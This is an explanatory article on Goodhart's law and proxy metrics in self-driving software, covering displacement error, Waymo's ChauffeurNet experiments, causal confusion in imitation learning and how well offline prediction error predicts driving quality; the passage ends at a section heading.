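# Proxy metrics and real goals in automated systems: self-driving cars and Goodhart's law

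## What a proxy metric is, and what Goodhart's law says

A proxy metric, or proxy, is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they want. Schools use exam marks to measure learning, and governments use national income to measure how well their citizens live. Engineers rely on proxies especially heavily because a learning program can only improve a number that someone has told it how to compute. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once someone makes it a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made the remark about the money supply in 1975. Writers on education, public policy and machine learning have since adopted it.

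The goal of a self-driving car, meaning the outcome people want it to bring about, is a trip on which everyone arrives and nobody gets hurt. Developers can't give that goal directly to a training program, but they can record people driving, have the software plan a path for each recorded moment, and measure how far the planned path is from the one the human took. The average of those distances is the displacement error, and a car with a low displacement error drives much like a person.

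A learning program adjusts the software to reduce a training metric. The developer then uses an evaluation metric to judge the result, usually on recordings held back from training. The two can be the same metric or different ones. For example, a developer might train on displacement error and then evaluate by counting collisions in a simulator. Simulated collisions are still a proxy, but they are closer to the real goal. If the car has a low displacement error but collides often in the simulator, the developer learns that displacement error is missing something important. A developer who uses displacement error for both would not find this out, because the evaluation would miss the same failures as the training.

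Injuries are too rare to train on directly, and collecting the data means letting them happen. If a careful human driver injures someone once in a million kilometres, a fleet with the same rate has about a 5 per cent chance of driving three million kilometres without injuring anybody. The developer therefore needs roughly three million kilometres without an injury to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the software does no worse than the human. A large change to the software restarts the count.

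A crash is also a poor guide to what the developer should change. A car that revises its plan ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions in an hour. The mistake may have been the late braking, the speed a few seconds earlier, or the choice of lane before that, and the crash alone does not show which. Displacement error avoids these problems because it can be calculated for every moment of every recording, without putting anyone at risk.

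Average distance from the human path can also rank cars in the wrong order. Suppose car A follows the human path exactly, except in one moment out of 100, when it fails to brake and ends up 2 metres from where the human was. Its average error is 2 centimetres. Car B always drives 30 centimetres to the left of the human path and never hits anything. Its average error is fifteen times as large as A's, so it ranks lower, even though a passenger would choose it over A.

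Squaring the errors before averaging, a common way to penalise large ones more, still gives A the better score (0.04 against 0.09). Cubing them reverses the order (0.08 against 0.027), but a version of Car A that fails to brake in one moment out of 1,000 scores 0.008 on the cubed measure, which is again better than B. The score depends only on the size of the error in metres, but how much a metre matters depends on what is standing there.

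### How the number gets into the car

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce the recorded actions of an expert, here a human driver. The training program compares the software's choice with the human's at each recorded moment and adjusts the software to shrink the difference. This is a natural way to start, but the robotaxi company Waymo found with a network called ChauffeurNet that copying human drivers was not enough to avoid collisions.

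Measuring displacement error on a recording is an open-loop test, in which the developer compares the model's outputs with what happened, and those outputs never move the car. Car A's failure to brake counts as a 2-metre error, and the next moment of the recording begins with the car back where the human had put it. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in simulation or on the road, and its actions affect what happens next, so Car A hits whatever it failed to brake for.

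Instead of using the recordings, some developers write a reward function, a rule that gives a learning system points for what happens. For example, it might add points for each metre of progress and subtract points for a collision. The system then learns by trial and error to collect as many points as it can. These points are also a proxy, whether a person sets them by hand or a second model learns to award them from human ratings, as is common with language models.

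### Three wordings of the law

Goodhart was writing about monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities had adopted a new approach to managing money, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, described the experience that followed as "troublesome and at times unhappy". *Goodhart’s law* (2018), an online repost of a first-person account evidently by Goodhart himself, gives the background. Central banks wanted to control inflation, and each chose a monetary aggregate, which is one way of totalling the money in the economy, as an intermediate target. Each picked the aggregate that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Some decline was expected after the oil shock, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets.

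Goodhart made the point in a paper presented at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, which the Reserve Bank of Australia credits with the first reference to the law. He wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once someone leans on it as a means of control. A later account describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. In an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart remarked that he is better known for the line than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

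Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, had reached a similar conclusion earlier. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, places Campbell before Goodhart and treats the two as independent. Campbell's formulations go back to 1969, although the wording people now quote dates from the mid-1970s. In that wording, the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more the number is exposed to "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of Campbell's examples was a schooling experiment in Texarkana, where outside contractors who were paid to raise children's test scores taught the answers to specific items on the final test.

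The best-known wording came later still, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which discusses the spread of auditing in British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* gives the page as 308 and links the line to examination results.

Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern make different claims. Goodhart's is that a correlation tends to fail when someone uses it for control, even if nobody cheats. The later account also gives people a role, since those under control adjust their behaviour to meet the target and the authorities who set it would like to announce a success. Campbell's claim is mainly about people with something to gain, and it adds a second harm, since in Texarkana the teaching got worse along with the test. Strathern's version leaves out the statistics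 and the word "tend", which makes it easy to remember but too strong, because plenty of measures survive some use as targets.

The difference matters for driving software. Campbell's version poorly fits a network that reduces displacement error, because the network has no personal stake in the result and no motive to deceive anyone. Goodhart's version fits it well. A company that publishes figures about its own cars is much closer to Campbell's contractors.

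### Four mechanisms

None of the three wordings explains why a measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the standard breakdown into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Its examples involve wind speeds, school tests and cobras, but all four mechanisms can also occur in driving.

Regressional failure requires only an imperfect measurement. Suppose a company trains 1,000 versions of its driving software, sends each on a short test drive and keeps the one with the best score. Each score is the version's true quality plus an error, such as a boost from light traffic that day. The winner is probably both good and lucky, because choosing the highest score favors both quality and luck.

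The size of the effect is easy to calculate when true quality and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The score, which is their sum, then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 normal draws averages about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average each accounts for half of the winning score, and the winner's true quality is about 2.3. The best version in the batch, which the company cannot identify, has a true quality of about 3.2 on average.

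More optimisation pressure, meaning a harder search for whatever raises the score, widens the gap between the score and true quality. With ten versions to choose from, the winner would score about 2.2 and have a true quality of about 1.1. Going from ten versions to 1,000 doubles both the winner's true quality and the amount by which its score exceeds that quality.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of reasoning agents, describes it as apparently the easiest of the four to beat: "just use Bayes". Both are right, because a company that knows the two spreads can halve the winning score to get an unbiased forecast, but halving every score doesn't change the ranking. The company still picks the same version and misses the best one.

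Extremal failure happens when the search leaves the range in which anyone checked the proxy. One form comes from a model that is too simple. Suppose an engineer measures braking distances of about 5 metres at 30 kilometres an hour and 14 metres at 50, then draws a straight line through them. The line works well at town speeds, but braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at 120 kilometres an hour the line gives about 45 metres when the car needs about 79. Software that searches for the fastest speed the formula allows will move toward high speeds, where the formula is most wrong.

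In the other form, extremal failure, the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes. A longer gap to the car in front means a safer drive, but only up to a point. A car that maximises the gap will crawl along a motorway while other drivers swerve round it. *Embedded Agency* treats extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure, since behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning. That seems correct for cars, because a thousand good drives in town provide almost no evidence about how a car will behave at 120 kilometres an hour.

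In the causal mechanism, acting on the proxy breaks its correlation with the goal. Suppose drivers who seldom brake hard also seldom crash, because they are attentive. An engineer notices the correlation and limits how hard the car may brake. Hard braking disappears from the logs, but the car is no better at detecting hazards, and it now stops later when a child runs into the road. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this kind of failure does not require any mistake about the original relationship. The correlation among human drivers was real until the engineer's action broke it. They distinguish cases by whether the action changes a common cause of the proxy and the goal, a link in the causal chain between them, or, as with the brakes, the proxy itself.

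Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims. For example, a city that wants safe streets might license driverless cars by their performance on a fixed test route. A company that mainly wants the licence could then tune its software to each junction on that route and pass with a car that is ordinary everywhere else. Manheim and Garrabrant classify such incentive schemes as the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Goodhart has since returned to the subject in *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which models people who, at some loss to themselves, alter the data used to make predictions about them. It shows how a prediction formula then goes wrong even though its training data were clean.

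The mechanisms often occur together. If the company with the test route also tries out 1,000 versions on it, the winning score reflects both tuning and luck.

### Neth's objection

All this assumes that replacing a goal with a proxy is bad. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth agrees that something goes wrong when people swap a complex value for a simple number, but finds it "not entirely clear what the problem is". The usual explanation, that the number distorts the value by leaving part of it out, is not enough, because every proxy does that by definition. Leaving things out is also part of what makes proxies useful, since a rough number can guide a decision when the true value is too complicated to measure. Displacement error, for example, omits most of what matters in driving but still separates a network that can follow a road from one that cannot. Critics of proxies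 therefore need to identify a condition under which maximising one does harm.

Neth then gives two, using a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. A state of the world is a list of features, each with a lowest possible level. More of any feature is good, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. True value depends on all the features, but the proxy counts only some. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximizing such a proxy drives every uncounted feature to its lowest level. If an uncounted feature were still above its minimum, lowering it would free resources to raise a counted one, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

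Whether that is harmful depends on the starting point, as one of Neth's examples shows. The example has two features, x and y, neither of which can be negative. The true value is x + y, the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. Maximising the proxy takes y to 0 and x to about 4.25, so the true value is also about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started at x = y = 3, where the true value was 6, but a small gain for someone who started at x = y = 2, where it was 4. Both could have reached about 6.6 by maximising the true value instead.

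Neth's two conditions correspond to two senses of "harm". Under Minimal Balance, the best achievable state always keeps at least one uncounted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome, though it may still beat doing nothing. Actual Balance is stronger. It requires that some uncounted feature is above its minimum today, and that every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's state. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave things worse than they began. The start at 3 meets this condition, unlike the start at 2.

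Suppose a self-driving car's reward function counts speed and smoothness but omits the distance the car keeps from cyclists. The car currently keeps some distance. If no gain in speed could make up for losing that distance entirely, Actual Balance holds, and enough optimisation will make the car worse than it was at the start.

This mostly answers the objection for proxies that leave something out. But displacement error in the two-car example does include Car A's failure to brake. It counts those 2 metres the same as 2 metres of harmless drift. Neth notes that a proxy may include all the right features but give them the wrong weights, and lists this among the cases the model does not directly handle.

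In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the result of over-optimising a measure depends on how the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is distributed, whatever its source. What matters is the tail of the distribution, or how often very large discrepancies occur. They call the law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal and strong when it does damage, and the law is more likely to hold when the tail is long. In the calculation with 1,000 versions, the errors were normally distributed, so very large ones almost never occurred, and a wider search kept improving the true result, though by only half as much as the measure indicated. Car A's discrepancy is distributed much less favourably, with none in 99 moments and a collision in the hundredth.

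Neth acknowledges a limit that matters more in practice, which is that the results describe where optimisation ends up in the long run but not how quickly it gets there. Optimising a proxy may improve the true outcome for a long time before it starts to do harm, or it may do harm from the first step. A developer deciding whether to train a car for another week needs to know whether it has passed the point where harm begins, and can't tell from the fact that the proxy is still improving.

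## Waymo's ChauffeurNet: copying human drivers was not enough to avoid collisions

In December 2018, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale of Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, published *ChauffeurNet*. They trained a network to drive using about 60 days of recordings of good human driving. When they trained it only to match the recordings, it hit a parked car in 10 of 20 simulated attempts to get past one. They then added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, along with some deliberately distorted training examples. The final network hit the parked car in 2 of 20 attempts, although it matched the human drivers less closely.

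### How the network copied a driver

ChauffeurNet worked from a drawing of the scene from above rather than from camera images. A separate perception system located the vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians and traffic lights, and software drew them on a plan covering 80 by 80 metres, with 64 metres visible ahead of the car. The drawing also showed the lanes and stop signs from a map, the speed limits, the intended route, the car's outline, and dots marking where the car had been over the past eight seconds. From this, the network produced the positions the car should reach every fifth of a second for the next two seconds, and a controller turned them into steering and acceleration. Because the input was a drawing, the researchers could draw situations that nobody had recorded, and most of their fixes depended on this.

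Sixty days of continuous driving, at five examples a second, comes to about 26 million examples. The researchers left out long stops and motorway driving, where a 64-metre view is too short.

Training reduces a number called the imitation loss, which measures how far the network's output is from what the human did. For each of the ten points, the network spreads a total probability of 1 over the squares of the drawing, each 20 centimetres wide. The main term of the loss is

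L = −log P(x\*, y\*)

where (x\*, y\*) is the square that the human driver had reached by then. A probability of 0.5 on that square gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Further terms compare the car's heading, speed and outline with the human's.

The formula includes only the probability the network gives to the human's square. If that probability is 0.9, this term is the same whether the other 0.1 falls on empty road or on the side of a parked van. Unlike displacement error, it also does not grow with distance from the human path.

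### Nothing to copy in a near miss

The drivers in the recordings drove well, so the data lacked examples of recovering from mistakes. Waymo's *Learning to Drive* (2018), a blog post about the research, explains that the company did not want its drivers to have near-collisions or climb kerbs just to show a network how to recover. The recordings therefore included many cars passing a parked van at a safe distance, but no cars heading straight for one at speed.

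A network can reduce its imitation loss on such data without producing an emergency manoeuvre. Bansal and colleagues write that, with no real collisions in the data, the idea of avoiding them is only "implicit" and "will not generalize well". Another 60 days of careful driving would not have supplied the missing examples.

### How small errors grow

In an open-loop test, the network's errors do not affect its next input, but on the road they do. A car that drifts ten centimetres towards the kerb is now somewhere the human drivers seldom were. The network has fewer training examples from that position, so its next error is likely to be larger.

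Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Take a trip of T decisions, and a learner that chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations an expert meets. Count each bad moment as a cost of at most 1. The bound, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, is

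learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

Each of the T decisions has a probability of at most ε of being the first mistake. In the worst case, the learner never returns to familiar situations after that mistake and gets every remaining decision wrong, up to T of them. Multiplying T, ε and T gives T²ε.

If a car makes ten decisions a second and errs once in 100,000 decisions, a one-minute trip has 600 decisions and the upper bound on the expected number of errors is 3.6. For a two-minute trip, the bound is 14.4, because doubling the length quadruples it. If errors did not affect later decisions, the expected numbers would be 0.006 and 0.012.

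This quadratic growth is a worst case. Ross and colleagues point to tasks that reach it, but many stretches of road leave more room to recover. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* describes the growth as "the inability to get back on track" after a mistake. A car that drifts on a wide, empty street usually has time to steer back, but it may not have time next to a parked van on a narrow street.

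The bound also treats each decision as right or wrong, whereas steering is a matter of degree. For continuous actions like this, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system being controlled is stable. It also finds that expert data with good coverage of the possible situations avoids this growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites evidence that a better learning procedure alone cannot prevent exponential growth, so it studies exploratory data and having the system commit to several actions at once.

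Ross and colleagues had proposed getting that coverage with a method called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"). The learner drives, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the correct action, and the developer retrains it with these examples added to the training data. After enough rounds, the extra cost grows only in proportion to T, provided that an expert could recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps. They tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. With a real car, it means letting an unfinished network get into dangerous situations while an expert labels the correct actions, and Bansal and colleagues wanted a method that did not require this.

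### The stop sign

ChauffeurNet's input included the car's recent positions. In the recordings, a car that has been slowing for the past second usually keeps slowing. A network can therefore predict most of how a human driver stops at a stop sign from the spacing of those positions, without using the sign.

On the road, the dots come from the network's own driving. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a network that stops only if the trail already shows the car slowing down. It never stops, because nothing makes it start to slow. An open-loop test would not expose this failure, because the recorded trail always includes the human's deceleration.

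### The repairs

To remove the shortcut, the researchers deleted the trail from half of the training examples and left only the car's current position. They called this technique "past motion dropout". On those examples, the network could reduce its loss only by using the sign, the traffic lights and the other road users.

The recordings lacked examples of mistakes and recoveries, so the researchers created some by altering recorded trajectories. They moved the car at the midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve from the original start, through the new midpoint, to the original end. The second half of the curve shows the car returning to its path from a bad position. The researchers discarded curves too sharp to drive but kept those that ran off the road or into another vehicle. Altered examples counted a tenth as much as real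 ones in training, so that the network would not learn to swerve.

A trajectory that hits something is a bad model to copy, so the training also needed penalties. The collision loss measures how much the car's predicted outline overlaps with other road users:

L_collision = average over all squares of B(x, y) × Obj(x, y)

B is the predicted probability that the car covers a square, and Obj is 1 if another road user is there and 0 otherwise. An off-road loss similarly penalizes overlap with squares outside the road. If the network had trained only on the original recordings, the collision loss would have stopped being useful early in training, because a network that stays close to the human path almost never overlaps with other road users. The bent trajectories include artificial collisions, so the loss stays useful throughout training.

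When a bent example ends in a collision, the imitation loss rewards the network for copying the crash while the collision loss penalises it. To resolve this conflict, the researchers used imitation dropout, which switches off the imitation losses for a random half of the examples. One of the remaining losses still keeps the car on the recorded line, regardless of its speed.

### Five models on the same tests

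The researchers trained five models, M0 to M4, to find out what each change contributed. All five had past motion dropout. They all did well on simple tests of stop signs, red lights and lane following, with 20 scenarios for each, so pure imitation was good enough for ordinary driving.

In the harder tests, the self-driving car had a parked car in its way, started off-centre and at an angle on the approach to a bend, or had a slower car in front. Each test had 20 scenarios, so 5 per cent in these *ChauffeurNet* results is one scenario.

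| Model | Training | Parked car: passes / collides / stuck | Off-centre start: recovers / stuck | Slow car: slows / collides / stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Imitation only | 20 / 50 / 30% | 0 / 100% | 75 / 0 / 25% |
| M1 | M0 plus bent trajectories | 55 / 45 / 0% | 50 / 50% | 95 / 5 / 0% |
| M2 | M1 plus collision, off-road and related losses | 40 / 60 / 0% | 50 / 50% | 95 / 5 / 0% |
| M3 | M2 with imitation at half weight | 55 / 45 / 0% | 100 / 0% | 100 / 0 / 0% |
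| M4 | M2 with imitation dropout | 90 / 10 / 0% | 100 / 0% | 85 / 5 / 10% |

The off-centre start is the most direct test of compounding errors. M0 never recovered from it. Adding training examples of cars returning to their path, with no change to the loss, let the model recover in half of the scenarios, the ones with lower starting speeds.

Adding the collision penalty while leaving imitation at full strength did not help with the parked car. M2 hit it 12 times and M1 hit it 9 times, a difference that could be due to chance. M3 and M4 both give imitation half its weight on average. M3 halves the weight on every example and still hit the car 9 times, while M4 removes imitation entirely from half the examples and hit it twice. This is probably because the penalty had little effect as long as every example also rewarded the network for copying.

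M4 did worse than M3 in the slow-car scenarios, failing in 3 of 20 while M3 failed in none. In two of those failures, M4 tried too aggressively to pass the slower car and grazed the left edge of the road. M0 never hit the slow car, but it got stuck in five scenarios.

The researchers chose situations that would show the differences between the models, so these percentages are not crash rates for ordinary driving. Some of the fastest approaches to the parked car may also have left no time to avoid it. But M0 got past the parked car 4 times and M4 18 times, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

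The researchers then compared M0 and M4 in an open-loop test on 10,000 recorded examples, and M0 had the lower displacement error. A developer choosing between them on that basis would have picked M0, even though it could not recover from a bad position and usually failed to get past a parked car.

M4's higher error is expected because half of its training examples did not reward it for imitating the human driver. A second open-loop test, on bent trajectories, gives a more useful comparison. M0 had larger errors than M1 on this test, although it had done better on ordinary recordings by the same distance measure. The fault therefore lay partly in the choice of test moments, since M0's weakness showed up once the test included cars that were out of position. This is close to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure, because the ordinary test checked the proxy only where human drivers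 had been. Two models are too few to show how often prediction error and driving quality rank models differently, but other researchers have studied this across many models.

The team also checked that M4 was stopping because of the stop sign. When they erased the sign from the drawing, the simulated car no longer stopped. M4 behaved correctly in all 20 scenarios, with and without the sign. It then drove a Chrysler Pacifica minivan on Waymo's private test track, where it followed a curved lane and handled stop signs and turns. It did not replace the software in Waymo's other cars, which Waymo described at the time as a combination of machine learning and explicit reasoning. Bansal and colleagues acknowledged that their network was "not yet fully competitive" with such planners.

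### Braking because the brake light is on

A year later, *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gave a general account of shortcuts like the one at the stop sign. In its example, the camera view includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images can predict braking very accurately from the light. Once the network is driving, it brakes only when the light is on, but the light comes on only when it brakes. Covering the dashboard forces the network to respond to a pedestrian in the road instead, so it drives better even though it has less information.

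The brake light is an explanatory example, and the experiments used simpler tasks: a car too weak to drive straight out of a valley, a simulated one-legged robot, and three Atari games. De Haan and colleagues trained identical networks on the same demonstrations in two versions of each task. In one version, the input included the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the screen. In the other, the number was random noise or the screen had no symbol.

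All the networks reached almost zero error on recordings held back from training. When they took control, the networks that weren't given the previous action came closer to the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Those that were given it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network given the previous action had the lower error on held-back recordings but also the lower score in the game, the same reversal as with M0 and M4.

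De Haan and colleagues reproduce driving results from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without the car's past positions.

| Input | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

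The collision counts vary so much that they would be weak evidence alone, but the network that predicted the human driver less accurately did better on all three driving measures.

The remedy is to intervene by changing something on purpose and watching what follows. If someone switched the brake light on by hand, an expert would drive as before, which would show that the light does not cause the braking. Finding which inputs matter is difficult because each one either matters or does not, so n inputs allow 2ⁿ combinations. De Haan and colleagues compressed each Pong screen to 30 numbers, which still allows more than a billion combinations.

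They therefore trained one network that takes any combination of inputs as a setting and blanks out the rest. They then tried different combinations in the game, recorded each run's total score, and used linear regression to estimate which inputs helped. On the valley and robot tasks, this method identified the true causes and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of runs. It also matched the unconfounded network on two of the three Atari games. ChauffeurNet-style dropout helped much less on the valley and robot tasks and improved only one of the Atari games.

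A second version asked the expert what to do in the situations where the combinations disagreed most. It did as well as DAgger with far fewer questions; DAgger needed hundreds on the valley task and tens of thousands on the robot. But it did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreement with the expert is "an imperfect proxy for true environmental rewards". The version that did work used the game score, so it had to try out wrong guesses in the game. Doing the same for a car would require either a good simulator or some bad driving on a real road.

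### Cars that stay stopped

De Haan and colleagues added the misleading input deliberately, but *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes networks misled by an ordinary input, the car's speed. The networks were trained on camera images and speed in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In the training data, a car that is stationary at one moment is nearly always stationary at the next, so a speed of zero predicts no throttle very well. The trained networks stopped too often and had trouble setting off again, which Codevilla and colleagues named the inertia problem.

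They counted the trips that failed because the car did not try to use the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these trips rose as the training data increased from 2 hours to 100, and 10 hours gave the best overall results in most conditions. Extra hours mostly added more common situations, which strengthened the misleading pattern, while the informative moments stayed rare. Bad human driving cannot explain this, because the expert driver in these recordings was a program with access to the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian.

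As a partial fix, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to estimate its own speed from the camera image, which encouraged it to use visual cues such as traffic lights and free space. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the success rate rose from 66 to 90 per cent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, but only from 54 to 56 per cent in moderate traffic. Some cars still stayed stopped.

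Removing the speed from the input would not be enough, because two successive camera frames also reveal how the car is moving. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light that turns green. A program that always repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only once, when the driver switches from brake to throttle. If the recording has 600 moments, the program scores 99.8 per cent, but on the road it never sets off. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem.

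They looked for it in six simulated robots by testing how well a robot's last nine actions predicted its next one. In all six, the imitator was more predictable than the expert it had learned from. For a running robot called HalfCheetah, the error in predicting the imitator's next action was about a third of the error for the expert, and some imitators never started to move. Across the six tasks, imitators that repeated themselves more tended to score lower.

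Their remedy trains a second network to recover the previous action from the first network's internal representation, and penalises the first network when the second succeeds. The penalty excludes information that also helps predict the next action, because removing it would make the task much harder. The method has the advantage over DAgger and interventions that it needs only recordings. It improved performance significantly across the simulated tasks, though none of them involved a car.

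### Can more data remove the shortcut?

In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) note that classical theory suggests imitation error should vanish with unlimited data, yet in practice imitation often leads to unsafe behaviour. One reason they give is hidden influences on the expert. For example, a driver may slow down because of a siren that the car's sensors did not record. More recordings of the same kind would include more unexplained slowing but still leave out the siren.

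In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026), Guo, Dong and colleagues describe a case in which data cannot help at all. They leave a large robot model unchanged and add a small module to correct it. When the robot makes a mistake, a human operator takes over, and the module learns the difference between the operator's action and the one the model would have taken. If the model would have moved the arm 5 centimetres and the operator moved it 7, the module learns to add 2.

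The module's training target is the operator's action minus the model's intended action. If the module also receives the intended action as an input, it can subtract the 5 exactly, but it then has to predict the operator's 7 from scratch. Guo and colleagues prove that training the module this way is equivalent to training it to copy the operator directly. The large model's contribution cancels out, so a small module has to learn the whole task from a handful of examples. They call this shortcut "the exact solution of the imitation problem, which no amount of data removes". Leaving the intended action out of the input avoids it. With that change and two hours of human data, a robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10.0 to 53.3 per cent.

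The proof does not apply to driving. Guo and colleagues contrast their case with the inertia and copycat problems, in which the speed or the previous action predicts the right action without being the reason for it. In principle, data with enough examples of cars setting off and braking could separate the cause from the coincidence. The CARLA results show that collecting more ordinary driving data is not enough.

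Researchers also disagree about the diagnosis. Guo and colleagues cite one earlier paper that rejected causal confusion as the explanation and blamed the feedback between a learner's actions and its later inputs, the process behind compounding errors. Causal confusion would favour removing or disguising an input, while feedback would favour collecting data from the learner's own driving. ChauffeurNet used a version of both remedies, which may be why it does not settle the disagreement. Guo and colleagues describe the whole family of problems as "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

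### Imitation in driving systems since 2025

Most learned driving systems still start with imitation. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (2026) states that end-to-end driving, in which one network goes from sensor data to a driving plan, "has predominantly relied on open-loop imitation learning". Its system learns the path by imitation but chooses the speed by scoring several candidates with a function trained on physical safety constraints. *CLEAR* (2026) similarly notes that most driving models built on language models train mainly to reduce the distance from an expert's path. CLEAR also begins with imitation, then continues with closed-loop trial and error, where a reward function replaces that distance as the proxy.

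Waymo has moved further from pure copying. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system built around one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. According to the blogger bengravell's summary, *Waymo AI*, the system has a learned driver, a learned simulator for it to practise in and a learned critic to judge it, while a separate safety validator checks the driver's output. Waymo (2026) warned in August that a single network running from camera pixels to steering commands risks failures that are hard to understand. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that the company sees competitors increasingly relying on such systems. Waymo has a commercial interest in that comparison, but its 2018 experiment had already shown what pure imitation could miss, even when a separate perception system handled part of the task.

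A recent project on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, started with a model that had a weakness much like M0's. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports that before closed-loop training, the model had 2.5 to 3.8 times as many steering failures as frontal collisions. The team retrained 5 per cent of the model's parameters on the results of its own driving in reconstructed street scenes, and let the existing system keep controlling speed. A penalty for passing too close to obstacles improved the model when it trained without a teacher, but made no measurable difference once a teacher supplied target paths. According to the paper, other systems now score close to human drivers on open-loop benchmarks, but these scores reflect closed-loop driving ability "only weakly".

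## Driving benchmarks: does a low prediction error mean good driving?

Several studies have compared prediction error with driving quality across larger groups of models than ChauffeurNet's M0 and M4. Their results matter because few research groups can test on real roads, so most rank their models on a benchmark, a shared set of recordings or simulated routes with an agreed way of scoring.

In these studies, average distance from the human path is a poor guide for choosing between systems of different designs. Scores based on collisions and road edges are better guides, though the evidence for them is limited. Prediction error is most useful for comparing models that differ mainly in size.

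### Forty-five models in one simulator

For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer a car in the CARLA simulator. Each network received a camera image, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left", and predicted the steering angle. The expert driver was a program that knew the position of every vehicle, and it also controlled the throttle and brake during the tests. The networks differed in depth, training method and amount of training data, which ranged from 0.2 to 80 hours.

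The researchers measured each network's average squared steering error on held-back recordings, then let it drive 25 trips in an unfamiliar town and weather and counted how many it completed. The correlation between steering error and trips completed was only 0.39 in size, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring that gives 0.15, so steering error accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in trips completed.

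That figure excludes the half of the models with the largest errors. Comparing only similar models tends to weaken a correlation, but a developer usually has to choose among models that already predict well.

Changing the recordings raised the correlation to 0.54 when the expert's steering included random errors and corrections, and to 0.77 when the recordings came from three cameras, two of them pointing 30 degrees to the sides. The view from a side camera resembles the view from a car that has turned off its path, so this test includes situations that the expert never drove into. ChauffeurNet's bent trajectories also included such situations, which exposed M0's weakness.

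Changing the error formula helped less. Absolute error reached 0.61, and a cruder measure that only counts how often the network confuses left, right and straight on reached 0.65. Weighting each error by the car's speed didn't help, even though a steering mistake does more harm at high speed.

Two of the models had similar prediction errors but drove very differently. One crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. Their steering looked similar over time, except for one large, brief error the crashing model made in a turn. Averaging over the whole recording hides an error like that, just as it hid Car A's failure to brake.

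The researchers also tested whether the metrics could be used to choose between designs. For each of six design choices, such as the depth of the network, they checked in two towns whether the option with the lowest error also drove best. With squared error, it did in 6 of the 12 cases. There were two to four options each time, so guessing would have been right in four or five. With a measure of how often the steering is off by more than a tenth of the expert's angle, the option with the lowest error drove best in 10 cases.

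### Scoring well on nuScenes without cameras

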